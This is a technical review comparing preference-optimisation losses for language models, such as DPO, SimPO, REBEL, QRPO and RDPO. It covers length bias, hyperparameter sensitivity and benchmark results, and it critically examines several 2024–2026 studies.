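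The claim that absolute targets avoid displacement thus holds for stored pairs at a KL weight of β = 0.1, but it cannot explain QRPO's chat results. The main chat sweep used β from 0.0003 to 0.003, a range in which the probability of the preferred answers fell. Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat scores at 0.0003 and acknowledge that this regime relies on the network's generalisation to move probability towards better answers, without explicitly controlling where it goes. DPO relies on the same generalisation. Even at β = 0.1, the curves were measured only for QRPO, so they do not separate the effect of the absolute target from that of the large β.

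Training QRPO with a small β improved the model quickly at first and then degraded it sharply. Matrenok and colleagues think the cause is probably an accumulation of uncontrolled shifts in probability, and they advise against using such a small β in pipelines that must preserve many skills. The other three methods also had early peaks. For every method, two of the four selected chat models came from the first of the five checkpoints saved in a run.

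### How much longer DPO makes answers

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on one dialogue and one summarisation dataset. The preferred answers were only 5% longer than the rejected ones for dialogue and 8% longer for summaries, but the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the training data. A smaller KL weight led to longer answers.

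Their remedy subtracts a penalty α|y| from the reward in the KL-regularised objective, where |y| is the number of tokens. The usual derivation then gives DPO's loss with an extra term:

L = −E[ log σ( d_θ(x,y_w,y_l) + α|y_w| − α|y_l| ) ]

With the length penalty, the policy learns less from a pair when the winner is the longer answer, because length already accounts for part of the win, and more when the winner is shorter. At the same average length, models trained with the penalty had win rates close to 20% higher than ordinary DPO on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. Park and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between answer length and KL divergence from the starting model, so drifting far from that model doesn't fully explain long answers.

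### Measuring a preference for length

Matrenok and colleagues tested whether trained models favour the longer of two possible answers, which average length does not show. They had each model answer held-out prompts and measured each answer's length in standard deviations from the mean length of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. They then plotted the answer's implicit reward, β times the log-ratio, against this standardised length and fitted a line. The trained policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so a reward that rises with length suggests that the policy favours longer answers. They used the same implicit reward for SimPO, although SimPO trains on an average log-probability.

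For the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, DPO's line sloped upwards. SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's on average, but its line had the same slope. REBEL and QRPO showed a much weaker trend.

An upward slope can arise without any preference for length, because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. On answers sampled from the trained policy, the average log-ratio is a KL divergence, which is positive, so longer answers will tend to have larger log-ratios if each token contributes a similar amount. This may explain some of the slope for DPO and SimPO. The slope also scales with β, which was 0.01 for the DPO model and 10⁻⁶ for the REBEL model. Matrenok and colleagues report a rank correlation as well, which does not depend on β's scale.

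The finding that SimPO shortens answers does not hold in every study. Xiao and colleagues found that SimPO's average answer on AlpacaEval 2 was 13% longer than DPO's with a Mistral base model and 8% longer with a Llama-3 base model. The two studies used different scale factors, margins and training data for SimPO, any of which could affect length.

### Labels or loss as the source of length

Longer answers could come from the labels, if judges or reward models favour length, or from the loss. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length. Its proposed correction changes how the loss computes an answer's likelihood, and it shortened answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

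Xiao and colleagues truncated answers so that both in a pair had the same length, which helps separate these explanations. The table gives the average length of the models' own answers.

| Starting model | Length before training | After DPO | After DPO on truncated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 931 | 1,569 | 1,401 |
| Llama-3 base | 976 | 1,644 | 1,403 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1,932 | 1,998 | 1,615 |
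| Gemma-2-Instruct | 1,558 | 2,026 | 1,756 |

Truncation shortened DPO's answers in all four cases, so unequal lengths contribute to the growth in length. But with the two base models, 64% to 74% of that growth remained. Some of it may be legitimate, since these models start with very short answers and the training data favour fuller ones. Truncation also leaves the shorter answer complete, so the model can still learn from its ending when to stop. With SimPO, truncation made the answers of both base models longer, from 1,777 to 1,939 and 1,964, even though SimPO's division by length is only a constant factor for each pair when the lengths are equal. So the effect of length normalisation on output length evidently depends on more than the formula.

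The slope appears in the two methods trained on preferences, DPO and SimPO, but not in the two trained on rewards, REBEL and absolute-reward fitting. Whether a method sums over tokens can't explain this pattern, because REBEL uses the same log-ratios as DPO but shows little trend, while SimPO averages over tokens and shows as much trend as DPO.

### Whether preferences bring length bias back

Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that the cause is converting rewards to preferences. The reward model ArmoRM was trained to counteract length bias in its numerical score. On this account, REBEL and QRPO benefit from the corrected score, while DPO and SimPO lose the correction when scores are converted to preference labels.

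If scores are statistically independent of length, converting them to wins and losses cannot create a length bias, because the sign of the difference between two scores is also independent of length and the longer answer wins half the time. The explanation therefore works only if the correction leaves scores partly dependent on length. Suppose the longer answer scores 0.01 higher in nine pairs out of ten and 0.09 lower in the tenth. The average difference is zero, so REBEL's regression learns no preference for length. But the longer answer wins 90% of the pairs, so DPO learns a strong preference for longer answers.

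QRPO's result does not fit this account well. On Magpie-Air, the dataset behind the published slopes, QRPO compared each answer with only one reference answer per prompt. In the example above, that comparison would discard the sizes of the gaps, just as a preference label does. If the account were right, QRPO should have shown the same bias, but its line was nearly flat.

ArmoRM's scores also showed length bias in these experiments. Matrenok and colleagues note that ArmoRM's developers minimised the bias on UltraFeedback's original answers, but that they saw it return on other text. Their length adjustment for rewards indicates roughly how large the bias was. It lowered the average score of a Llama model trained with DPO on Magpie-Air's stored answers, without extra supervised fine-tuning, from 0.1903 to 0.1780, removing about a third of the model's gain over the starting model. This drop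 is consistent with the model writing long answers and ArmoRM favouring longer ones.

By the same measure, REBEL looks more like DPO than like QRPO. In Matrenok and colleagues' comparison of slopes for four Llama models, the adjustment lowered REBEL's score by 0.0048 and DPO's by 0.0039, left SimPO's almost unchanged, and raised QRPO's by 0.0033. All four models learned from the same stored answers after the same supervised fine-tuning, so the data source does not explain the difference. But their KL weights and learning rates varied, and REBEL's selected model trained for a full pass over the data, while the others stopped after about a fifth of one.

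A simple test of the conjecture would be to count how often the longer answer wins in Magpie-Air's labelled pairs. If it wins about half the time, that would rule out the labels as the source of the slope. A large majority of wins would support the conjecture for DPO and SimPO, but QRPO's flat line would still need another explanation.

### QRPO's long answers

On AlpacaEval 2, a raw win rate well above the length-controlled one usually means that the model writes longer answers than the baseline. The table gives the raw rate minus the length-controlled rate for the selected models, in percentage points.

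| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +6.0 | −5.1 | +7.7 | +0.2 |
| SimPO | +0.4 | −7.8 | +5.9 | −4.0 |
| REBEL | −0.8 | −1.7 | +5.8 | +4.0 |
| QRPO | +5.9 | +15.8 | +2.2 | −2.1 |

With Mistral, QRPO gained less from length than DPO did. With Llama on Magpie-Air, it gained as much as DPO did, despite the difference in their slopes. The gain was largest with Llama on UltraFeedback, where the raw win rate was 65.6% and the length-controlled rate was 49.8%. That model's ArmoRM score also rose after length adjustment, which suggests that its answers were long.

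Training on UltraFeedback's stored answers does not seem to fully explain why adjustment changed QRPO's score by 0.0052. Adjustment changed the scores of DPO, SimPO and REBEL by at most 0.0012 when they trained on the same answers.

A model that adds 300 tokens to every answer is verbose, but the slope between length and implicit reward can still be flat across its answers. If it rarely writes a short answer, the plot has few points that could show a preference for long ones. The abstract's claim that training on robust rewards "induces less length bias" is then true only of the slope. For a user or developer who wants concise answers, QRPO's largest win in the chat comparison is a counterexample to that claim.

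The adjusted rewards also need caution, because they are calculated as if score changed linearly with length. In a Llama run on Magpie-Air with random pairs of the model's own answers, adjustment raised QRPO's score from 0.1790 to 0.1994, which moved a mediocre model above the selected DPO, SimPO and REBEL models. A correction this large probably extrapolates far beyond the lengths at which the model was tested.

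### Changes inside the models

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, studied models' internal activations rather than the probabilities and lengths of their outputs. They trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback using six methods, including DPO and SimPO but not REBEL or QRPO. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

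For each layer, a linear probe (a simple classifier) was trained to identify the preferred answer from the difference between the two answers' activations. DPO made preferred and rejected answers harder to separate in Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, while SimPO left them about as separable as before. A crosscoder, which learns a common set of features for the model before and after training, showed that DPO had changed the direction of features that the two versions share, without making preferences easier to identify from the activations.

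Answer quality did not fall along with separability. On MT-Bench, DPO raised Llama-3.2's score from 6.33 to 6.45 and Qwen3's from 7.35 to 7.39, while the SimPO versions scored 6.62 and 7.33. With 80 graded turns per model, most of these differences are too small to interpret. A probe also measures only whether information is available in a simple form, not whether the model uses it when writing.

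KTO, which like QRPO learns from single answers, improved separability the most. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the heavier weight KTO's loss puts on undesirable answers. Other methods that learn from single answers need not use this weighting.

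## Independent comparisons of many loss functions

Two large studies from 2026 compared many of these losses without proposing a new one, so their authors had less reason to tune one method harder than the others. Neither study included REBEL or QRPO. A third study proposed its own methods, but it tests the idea behind REBEL, that knowing the size of the reward gap is useful in addition to knowing which response is preferred.

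### Eight losses in one pipeline

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight losses using the same two training stages. They fine-tuned base models (Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B) on about 208,000 dialogues from the UltraChat dataset, then trained them on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. They also ran separate experiments on Reddit summaries and mathematics, using Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters for the latter.

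The losses score answers differently. DPO, IPO, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero use the log-ratio, and SimPO uses the average log-probability per token. ORPO and ASFT use the log-odds, log(m/(1 − m)), where m is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

They also differ in how they combine the two scores in a pair. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the scores. NCA, Cal-DPO, APO-Zero and ASFT are pointwise losses, which push the winner's score up and the loser's score down separately. ASFT has the simplest form, with s_w and s_l for the two scores:

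L = −log σ( βs_w ) − log σ( −βs_l )

Every method ran with at least six values of β, and most ran with four learning rates. On Llama 8B, DPO and IPO had 18 runs each, and each pointwise method had between 24 and 36. SimPO had only seven because it used a single learning rate on that model.

ORPO and ASFT originally had no β and merged preference training with supervised fine-tuning. In a test with Llama 8B that used only UltraFeedback, separating the two stages raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1% for ORPO and from 14.5% to 16.4% for ASFT. In the main experiment, tuning β added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

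The table gives each method's best scores as percentages. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled, and the mathematics figures are averages over six benchmarks.

| Method | Llama 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 7B, mathematics | Qwen 14B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO (pairwise) | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
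| IPO (pairwise) | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO (pairwise) | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO (pairwise) | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero (pointwise) | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA (pointwise) | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO (pointwise) | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT (pointwise) | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

No method clearly beats DPO across these tests. ORPO leads DPO by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, which is small relative to the standard error of about 0.8 on each score. SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, but their confidence intervals overlap. On mathematics, DPO had the highest average at both model sizes. The choice of pairwise loss can still matter. With Mistral, SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO scored 15.9%, a gap well outside the confidence intervals.

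### Pairwise losses ahead of pointwise ones

On Llama 8B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. The average gap was 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues checked this with a permutation test. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, and the split into pairwise and pointwise losses gives the largest gap, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest this test can give. All three benchmarks used the same eight models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

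The gap depends on the model and the task. With Llama 3B, it was 0.5 points on length-controlled win rate and almost zero on MT-Bench. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, and APO-Zero, a pointwise loss, scored highest. On mathematics, the results for pairwise and pointwise losses overlapped at 7 billion parameters but not at 14 billion. With Mistral, the order was the same, but SimPO's length-controlled win rate was only 0.6 points above Cal-DPO's.

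The best evidence comes from losses that use the same score and differ only in how they combine it. ORPO and ASFT both use the log-odds, and ORPO's win rate on Llama 8B was 7.4 points higher than ASFT's. Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested AlphaPO's score in a pairwise and a pointwise loss. The pairwise version scored 0.2 points higher on mathematics at 7 billion parameters and 2.4 points higher at 14 billion.

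The AlphaPO test is a little unfair to the pointwise version. This kind of pointwise loss treats zero as the boundary between good and bad answers, but AlphaPO's score is never above zero because no token has a probability above one. Even an excellent answer can't score on the good side of the boundary.

The number of tuning runs does not explain the pairwise methods' lead on Llama 8B. Each length-controlled score in the table is the highest from that method's runs on the same benchmark, so methods with more runs had more chances of a lucky result, and the pointwise methods generally had more runs. The range of learning rates tested is a more serious concern. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest rate tested, 3×10⁻⁷, so an even lower rate might have narrowed the gap. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate tested, so they may also have had room to improve.

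### Prompt bias as an explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to prompt bias, their term for the average score a model gives to the answers to one prompt. Adding the same amount to both scores in a pair changes this average and a pointwise loss, but not a pairwise loss. Training with a pointwise loss therefore adjusts the average as well as the ranking of the answers. Because a pairwise loss doesn't constrain the average, both answers in a DPO pair can lose probability, but the lack of constraint may be an advantage here because the model can devote its limited capacity to ranking.

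Suppose the winner's score, multiplied by β, is −1 and the loser's is −3. The winner already scores higher, so DPO's loss pushes the two scores apart with a weight of only 0.12. A loss with ASFT's form still pushes the winner up with a weight of 0.73, and pushes the loser down with a weight of 0.05.

To test the idea, Gorbatovski and colleagues built an artificial task with 2,000 prompts, each represented by a number between 0 and 1. Each prompt had two answers with random quality scores, adjusted to average zero. In the biased version, both answers got a bonus of 0.9 if the prompt's number was below 0.5, which did not change which answer was better. The researchers trained a small neural network to produce a new score from the prompt's number and one answer's score, including any bonus. They varied the hidden layer from one to eight units and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions.

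All the losses ranked the pairs equally well without the bonus. When the bonus was added, networks trained on pointwise losses removed more of the difference between prompts than those trained on pairwise losses, as the hypothesis predicts. The two kinds of loss were similarly accurate with one hidden unit. Pairwise losses were clearly more accurate with three units, but the gap disappeared with more than four. Gorbatovski and colleagues compare these three cases to Llama 3B on UltraFeedback, Llama 8B on UltraFeedback, and Llama 3B on the easier summarisation task, respectively.

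The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but its design favours pairwise losses. A network can satisfy a pairwise loss by returning the answer's score unchanged, because that ranks every pair correctly. A pointwise loss also requires the network to work out which prompts carry the bonus and subtract it. The comparison with real models is loose too, because the researchers judged which tasks were hard, intermediate or easy after seeing where the gaps appeared. Measurements on the trained models partly support the mechanism. On Llama 8B, scores varied more between prompts after pairwise training, but the results for Llama 3B were mixed.

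### Whether this contradicts QRPO

QRPO also fits one answer at a time, yet its length-controlled win rate matched or beat DPO's in all four combinations of model and dataset that Matrenok and colleagues tested. The two findings may be compatible, because the pointwise losses in the larger study learn from a much less informative signal. No experiment has checked this inference, since Gorbatovski and colleagues tested neither QRPO nor REBEL.

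Their pointwise losses use only a winner or loser label and apply the same threshold to every prompt. Cal-DPO is the clearest example. Its loss combines a DPO-style term with a regression that gives every winner a target log-ratio of +1/(2β) and every loser −1/(2β). In terms of the pointwise regression, this amounts to giving winners a reward of +1/2 and losers −1/2, with β log Z(x) set to zero for every prompt. The loser therefore gets a negative target even if both answers are excellent, and the winner gets a positive one even if both are poor.

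QRPO's quantile reward depends only on how an answer ranks among answers to the same prompt, so the same constant is correct for every prompt. Two excellent answers can both have positive targets, and two poor ones can both have negative targets, as in the worked examples at β = 0.1.

This does not remove prompt bias entirely. QRPO's loss still changes when both log-ratios in a pair shift together. Stored answers may also be far better than the reference policy's on one prompt and no better on another, so the model still has to learn different average log-ratios for different prompts. If that uses up capacity, it should hurt QRPO's performance somewhat too. Either QRPO's richer signal outweighs this harm, or limited capacity is not the real reason the other pointwise losses did badly. Training a pairwise regression on the same quantile rewards would help to distinguish these explanations.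 REBEL's results cannot distinguish them, because Matrenok and colleagues trained it on raw rewards.

### Twenty variants of DPO on school mathematics

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained about 240 models in a single codebase called OXRL. All started from Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The training pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K, which has 7,473 school word problems for training and 1,319 for testing.

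The widest comparison covered 20 DPO variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs of each. Models trained with DPO answered 49.8% of the test problems correctly. ORPO had the highest score at 53.9%, and SimPO the lowest at 38.2%, 11.5 points below DPO. With 19 comparisons against DPO, some differences could look significant by chance, so Li used a stricter p-value threshold of 0.0026, which only the gap between SimPO and DPO met.

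No variant significantly beat DPO, but the comparison could have missed variants that are several points better. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. With five runs each, an equally variable method would need a lead of about 6 points to pass the significance threshold. Li's claim of an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference is far too optimistic given this spread.

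Li discovered that the code ignored the random seed when it ordered the training data, so supposedly separate runs were often identical. In the 20-variant comparison, 12 variants ended with exactly the same training loss in all five runs. Yet every variant's reported accuracy differs between runs. It is unclear why, since identical training should give identical answers when the model always picks the most probable token.

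After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three genuine seeds each. DPO averaged 49.1% and SimPO 38.7%, close to the earlier results. IPO averaged 52.2%, and its worst run (52.0%) beat DPO's best (49.6%). Three runs are few, but on this evidence IPO was better than DPO at this size. This seems to conflict with the headline result. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions did better still, at 54.4%.

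SimPO still did worse after the fix, but probably because of a bad setting. Li says the variants used their published default settings, yet lists a scale factor β_S of 0.1 and a margin γ of 0.5 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a β_S between 2.0 and 2.5. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned β_S, the best values were 0.5 to 2 for summaries and chat, and 20 for mathematics.

At β_S = 0.1, a margin of 0.5 requires the winner's average log-probability per token to exceed the loser's by 5, which makes its typical token about 150 times as likely. The weight on each pair also hardly changes during training, falling only from 0.62 when the two averages are equal to 0.60 when the winner leads by 1. Pairs the model already ranks correctly therefore get almost the same weight as pairs it ranks incorrectly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO without its weighting factor could cause a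 model to degenerate.

### SimPO's lead at 7 billion parameters

At 7 billion parameters the order changed. SimPO scored 85.8% on GSM8K, DPO 83.9% and supervised fine-tuning 76.4%. Li calls this a complete reversal caused by model size. However, the fix for the seeds did not extend to the 7-billion-parameter models, so each method had in effect one run. With 1,319 problems, the standard error of each score is about 1 point, so SimPO's 1.9-point lead over DPO could be chance.

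It also depends on how the test extracts the answers. The strict rule accepts an answer only in the expected format, while the flexible rule takes a number from elsewhere in the text. The table gives the percentage correct under each rule at 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
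| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.4 | 80.3 |

Under the flexible rule, DPO ranks first and SimPO fourth. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal and suggests that training without a reference policy helps a model learn the format. The table supports the narrower conclusion that SimPO's answers fitted the expected format best. It provides no evidence that SimPO made the model better at mathematics than DPO did. At 1.5 billion parameters, scores were similar under the two rules, so formatting does not explain SimPO's deficit there.

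Formatting distorted the results for the 3-billion-parameter model even more. Before training, it scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. Supervised fine-tuning raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%. DPO and SimPO lowered the flexible score slightly further. A developer who looked only at the strict scores would conclude that fine-tuning and DPO had improved the model.

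Li also changed the training method with model size, using LoRA at 7 billion parameters and full training at the smaller sizes. To separate the effect of LoRA from that of size, Li ran both kinds of training at 3 billion parameters and found differences of at most 1.6 points. This makes LoRA a less likely cause, but Li did no full training at 7 billion parameters, so LoRA's effect may be larger at that size.

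### Adding the size of the gap to preferences

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, ask how much a method gains from knowing by how much the winner is better. Their data contain a preference for each pair and a rating gap ΔR, the difference between two numerical ratings. Their main method, Rating DPO (RDPO), subtracts a multiple of this gap inside DPO's loss:

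L_RDPO = −E[ log σ( d_θ(x,y_w,y_l) − (β/β₁) · ΔR ) ]

Here d_θ is the implicit reward gap, and a smaller β₁ gives the ratings more influence. Pairs with a larger rating difference start with more weight. When β₁ = β, the initial weight is 0.5 for equal ratings and 0.88 for ratings that differ by 2. REBEL's update reverses once d_θ exceeds ΔR, whereas RDPO keeps pushing the answers apart, as DPO does.

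The main theorem bounds how far the trained policy falls short of the best one on the KL-regularised objective. The shortfall is at most of the order of

√( C · min( E_pref, E_rating ) )

E_rating is the mean squared error of the rating gaps, and C measures how well the data cover every policy the model could represent. E_pref, the error from learning with N preferences alone, is proportional to R²e^(4R)/N, where R is the largest possible reward. The guarantee is therefore better than DPO's when the ratings are accurate and no worse when they are poor.

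The factor e^(4R) appears because votes provide little information about large reward gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 10 produces one dissenting vote in about 22,000, so a dataset of realistic size cannot distinguish it from a gap of 20. Ratings record the difference directly. But the theorem compares upper bounds, and DPO's actual error may be smaller than its bound. Viano and colleagues describe the exponential factor as conjectured, but not proven, to be unavoidable in offline training.

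Two conditions also limit the theorem's practical use. It holds only when β₁ equals β · E_rating/E_pref, and developers know neither E_rating nor E_pref. The coverage constant C ranges over all policies in the class, so it can be very large, as can the constant in Song and colleagues' bound for DPO. A second version of the theorem requires coverage of only the optimal policy, but it adds a penalty that Viano and colleagues found numerically unstable.

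Their second method, ML-RDPO, adds DPO's loss to the squared loss of Distilled DPO, which fits the rating gap itself:

L = E[ −log σ( d_θ ) + ( ΔR − d_θ )²/(2V) ]

V is the assumed variance of the noise in the ratings. When the ratings are accurate, the bound for this method grows only polynomially with R. Viano and colleagues note that the same proof gives a similar bound for Distilled DPO, so the theory supports using accurate ratings but gives no reason to combine them with preferences. The argument for combining them applies when the ratings are noisy.

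### Results with rating gaps

Viano and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B on UltraFeedback, using its GPT-4 ratings. They measured win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge. RDPO came first in three of the six tests and second or third in the rest. ML-RDPO came first on AlpacaEval with Mistral and Zephyr. RPO, an earlier method that, like RDPO and ML-RDPO, uses both preferences and ratings, came first in the remaining test. DPO, IPO and SimPO, which use only preferences, and Distilled DPO, which uses only ratings, did not come first in any test.

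The hyperparameter settings make this weaker evidence than it appears. Viano and colleagues tried five values of β₁ for RDPO and five of V for ML-RDPO, while most baselines ran at β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. In a sweep by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the best β for DPO was 0.003 on Llama 8B and 0.005 on Mistral, 20 to 30 times smaller than 0.1. Viano and colleagues list different settings for IPO and Distilled DPO but none for SimPO, which suggests that SimPO ran at β_S = 0.1 here too.

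RDPO's extra term also weakens the regularisation. The main tests used β = β₁ = 0.1. With these values, if the ratings match the true rewards, RDPO has the same optimal policy as the ordinary objective with a KL weight of 0.05. Some of RDPO's lead over DPO with β = 0.1 may therefore come from letting the policy move further from the reference model.

ML-RDPO's lead over Distilled DPO is more likely to come from the training settings than from the added preferences. Setting the derivative of ML-RDPO's loss to zero gives d = ΔR + Vσ(−d), where d is the best implicit gap for a pair and ΔR is Distilled DPO's target. The chosen V was 0.01, so the two differ by less than 0.01 and the methods fit practically the same thing. But Distilled DPO used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, ten times lower than ML-RDPO's.

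Viano and colleagues also tested SmolLM2 models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, this time retuning the baselines. RPO and a squared-loss relative of RDPO did best at the smallest size, and RDPO was clearly ahead at the largest. ML-RDPO beat both DPO and Distilled DPO at all three sizes. These results are better evidence that rating gaps are useful, although the models are very small.

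In robustness tests, the benefit depended on the quality of the ratings. The researchers swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of Llama's training pairs. Performance fell quickly with β₁ = 1/40, a setting that relies heavily on the ratings, but barely changed with β₁ = 1/10. In another test with Mistral, ML-RDPO still beat DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

The results are encouraging but indirect evidence for REBEL. Its first iteration is the same regression as Distilled DPO, which was not the best performer. Methods that combine rating gaps with preferences won all six tests, but five of those wins were by RDPO and ML-RDPO, which had more tuning than most of the baselines.

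### How tuning, data and task change the order

Li cites an earlier study, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison and colleagues, 2024), which separated the effects of data, training procedure and loss but covered only two or three algorithms. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms over 3,500 runs. Li points out that it used a single model size, so its results cannot show whether the ranking changes with scale.

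SimPO's position relative to DPO shows how unstable a ranking can be. The last column gives SimPO's score minus DPO's in percentage points.

| Study | Model and test | SimPO's β_S | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | 1 | +2.5 |
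| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 20 | −4.0 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen 14B, GSM8K | 20 | −1.5 |
| Li | Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 0.1 | −11.5 |
| Li | Qwen 7B, GSM8K, strict rule | 0.1 | +2.0 |
| Li | Qwen 7B, GSM8K, flexible rule | 0.1 | −4.0 |

Both studies tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on GSM8K. SimPO with a tuned β_S was 4 points behind DPO, the same gap as under Li's flexible rule. SimPO came out ahead only under the strict rule. The gaps are equal by coincidence, since the starting models, training data and way of generating answers all differed, but the agreement adds to the doubt about SimPO's advantage at this size. On chat with Llama 8B, SimPO did at least as well as DPO. This pattern fits SimPO's weak coding results in the sweep by Matrenok and colleagues, and suggests that SimPO suits chat better than tasks with checkable answers.

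Tuning a method's hyperparameters can matter more than switching to another method. On Llama 8B, choosing a better β raised ASFT's win rate by 8.3 points, while the average gap between pairwise and pointwise losses was 5.1 points. With Zephyr, RDPO's win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 11.7% to 23.4% across five values of β₁. The starting model scored 15.1%, so a poor choice of β₁ left it worse than before training. The best value did not carry over to other model sizes. It was 0.1 for Zephyr and 0.005 for the SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion parameters.

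The amount of supervised fine-tuning data used before preference training also affected how the methods ranked. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated their comparison on Llama 8B models fine-tuned on 1% to 100% of UltraChat. With 10% of the data, all methods reached at least 95% of their full-data scores. With 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did best, which may mean that a reference policy helps most when the starting model is weak. ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO at 3%, although it came last with the full dataset.

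Differences between losses also shrank on tasks unlike the training data. Li took five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on GSM8K and tested them on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 competition problems. Their scores ranged only from 26.5% to 27.0%, whereas on GSM8K they had differed by up to 19.3 points. Each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order of the losses carries almost no information, although Li describes it as another reversal, with SimPO rising from last to second. The models' average scores on three general reasoning benchmarks differed by less than half a point, and all were within 0.3 points of the untrained model's.
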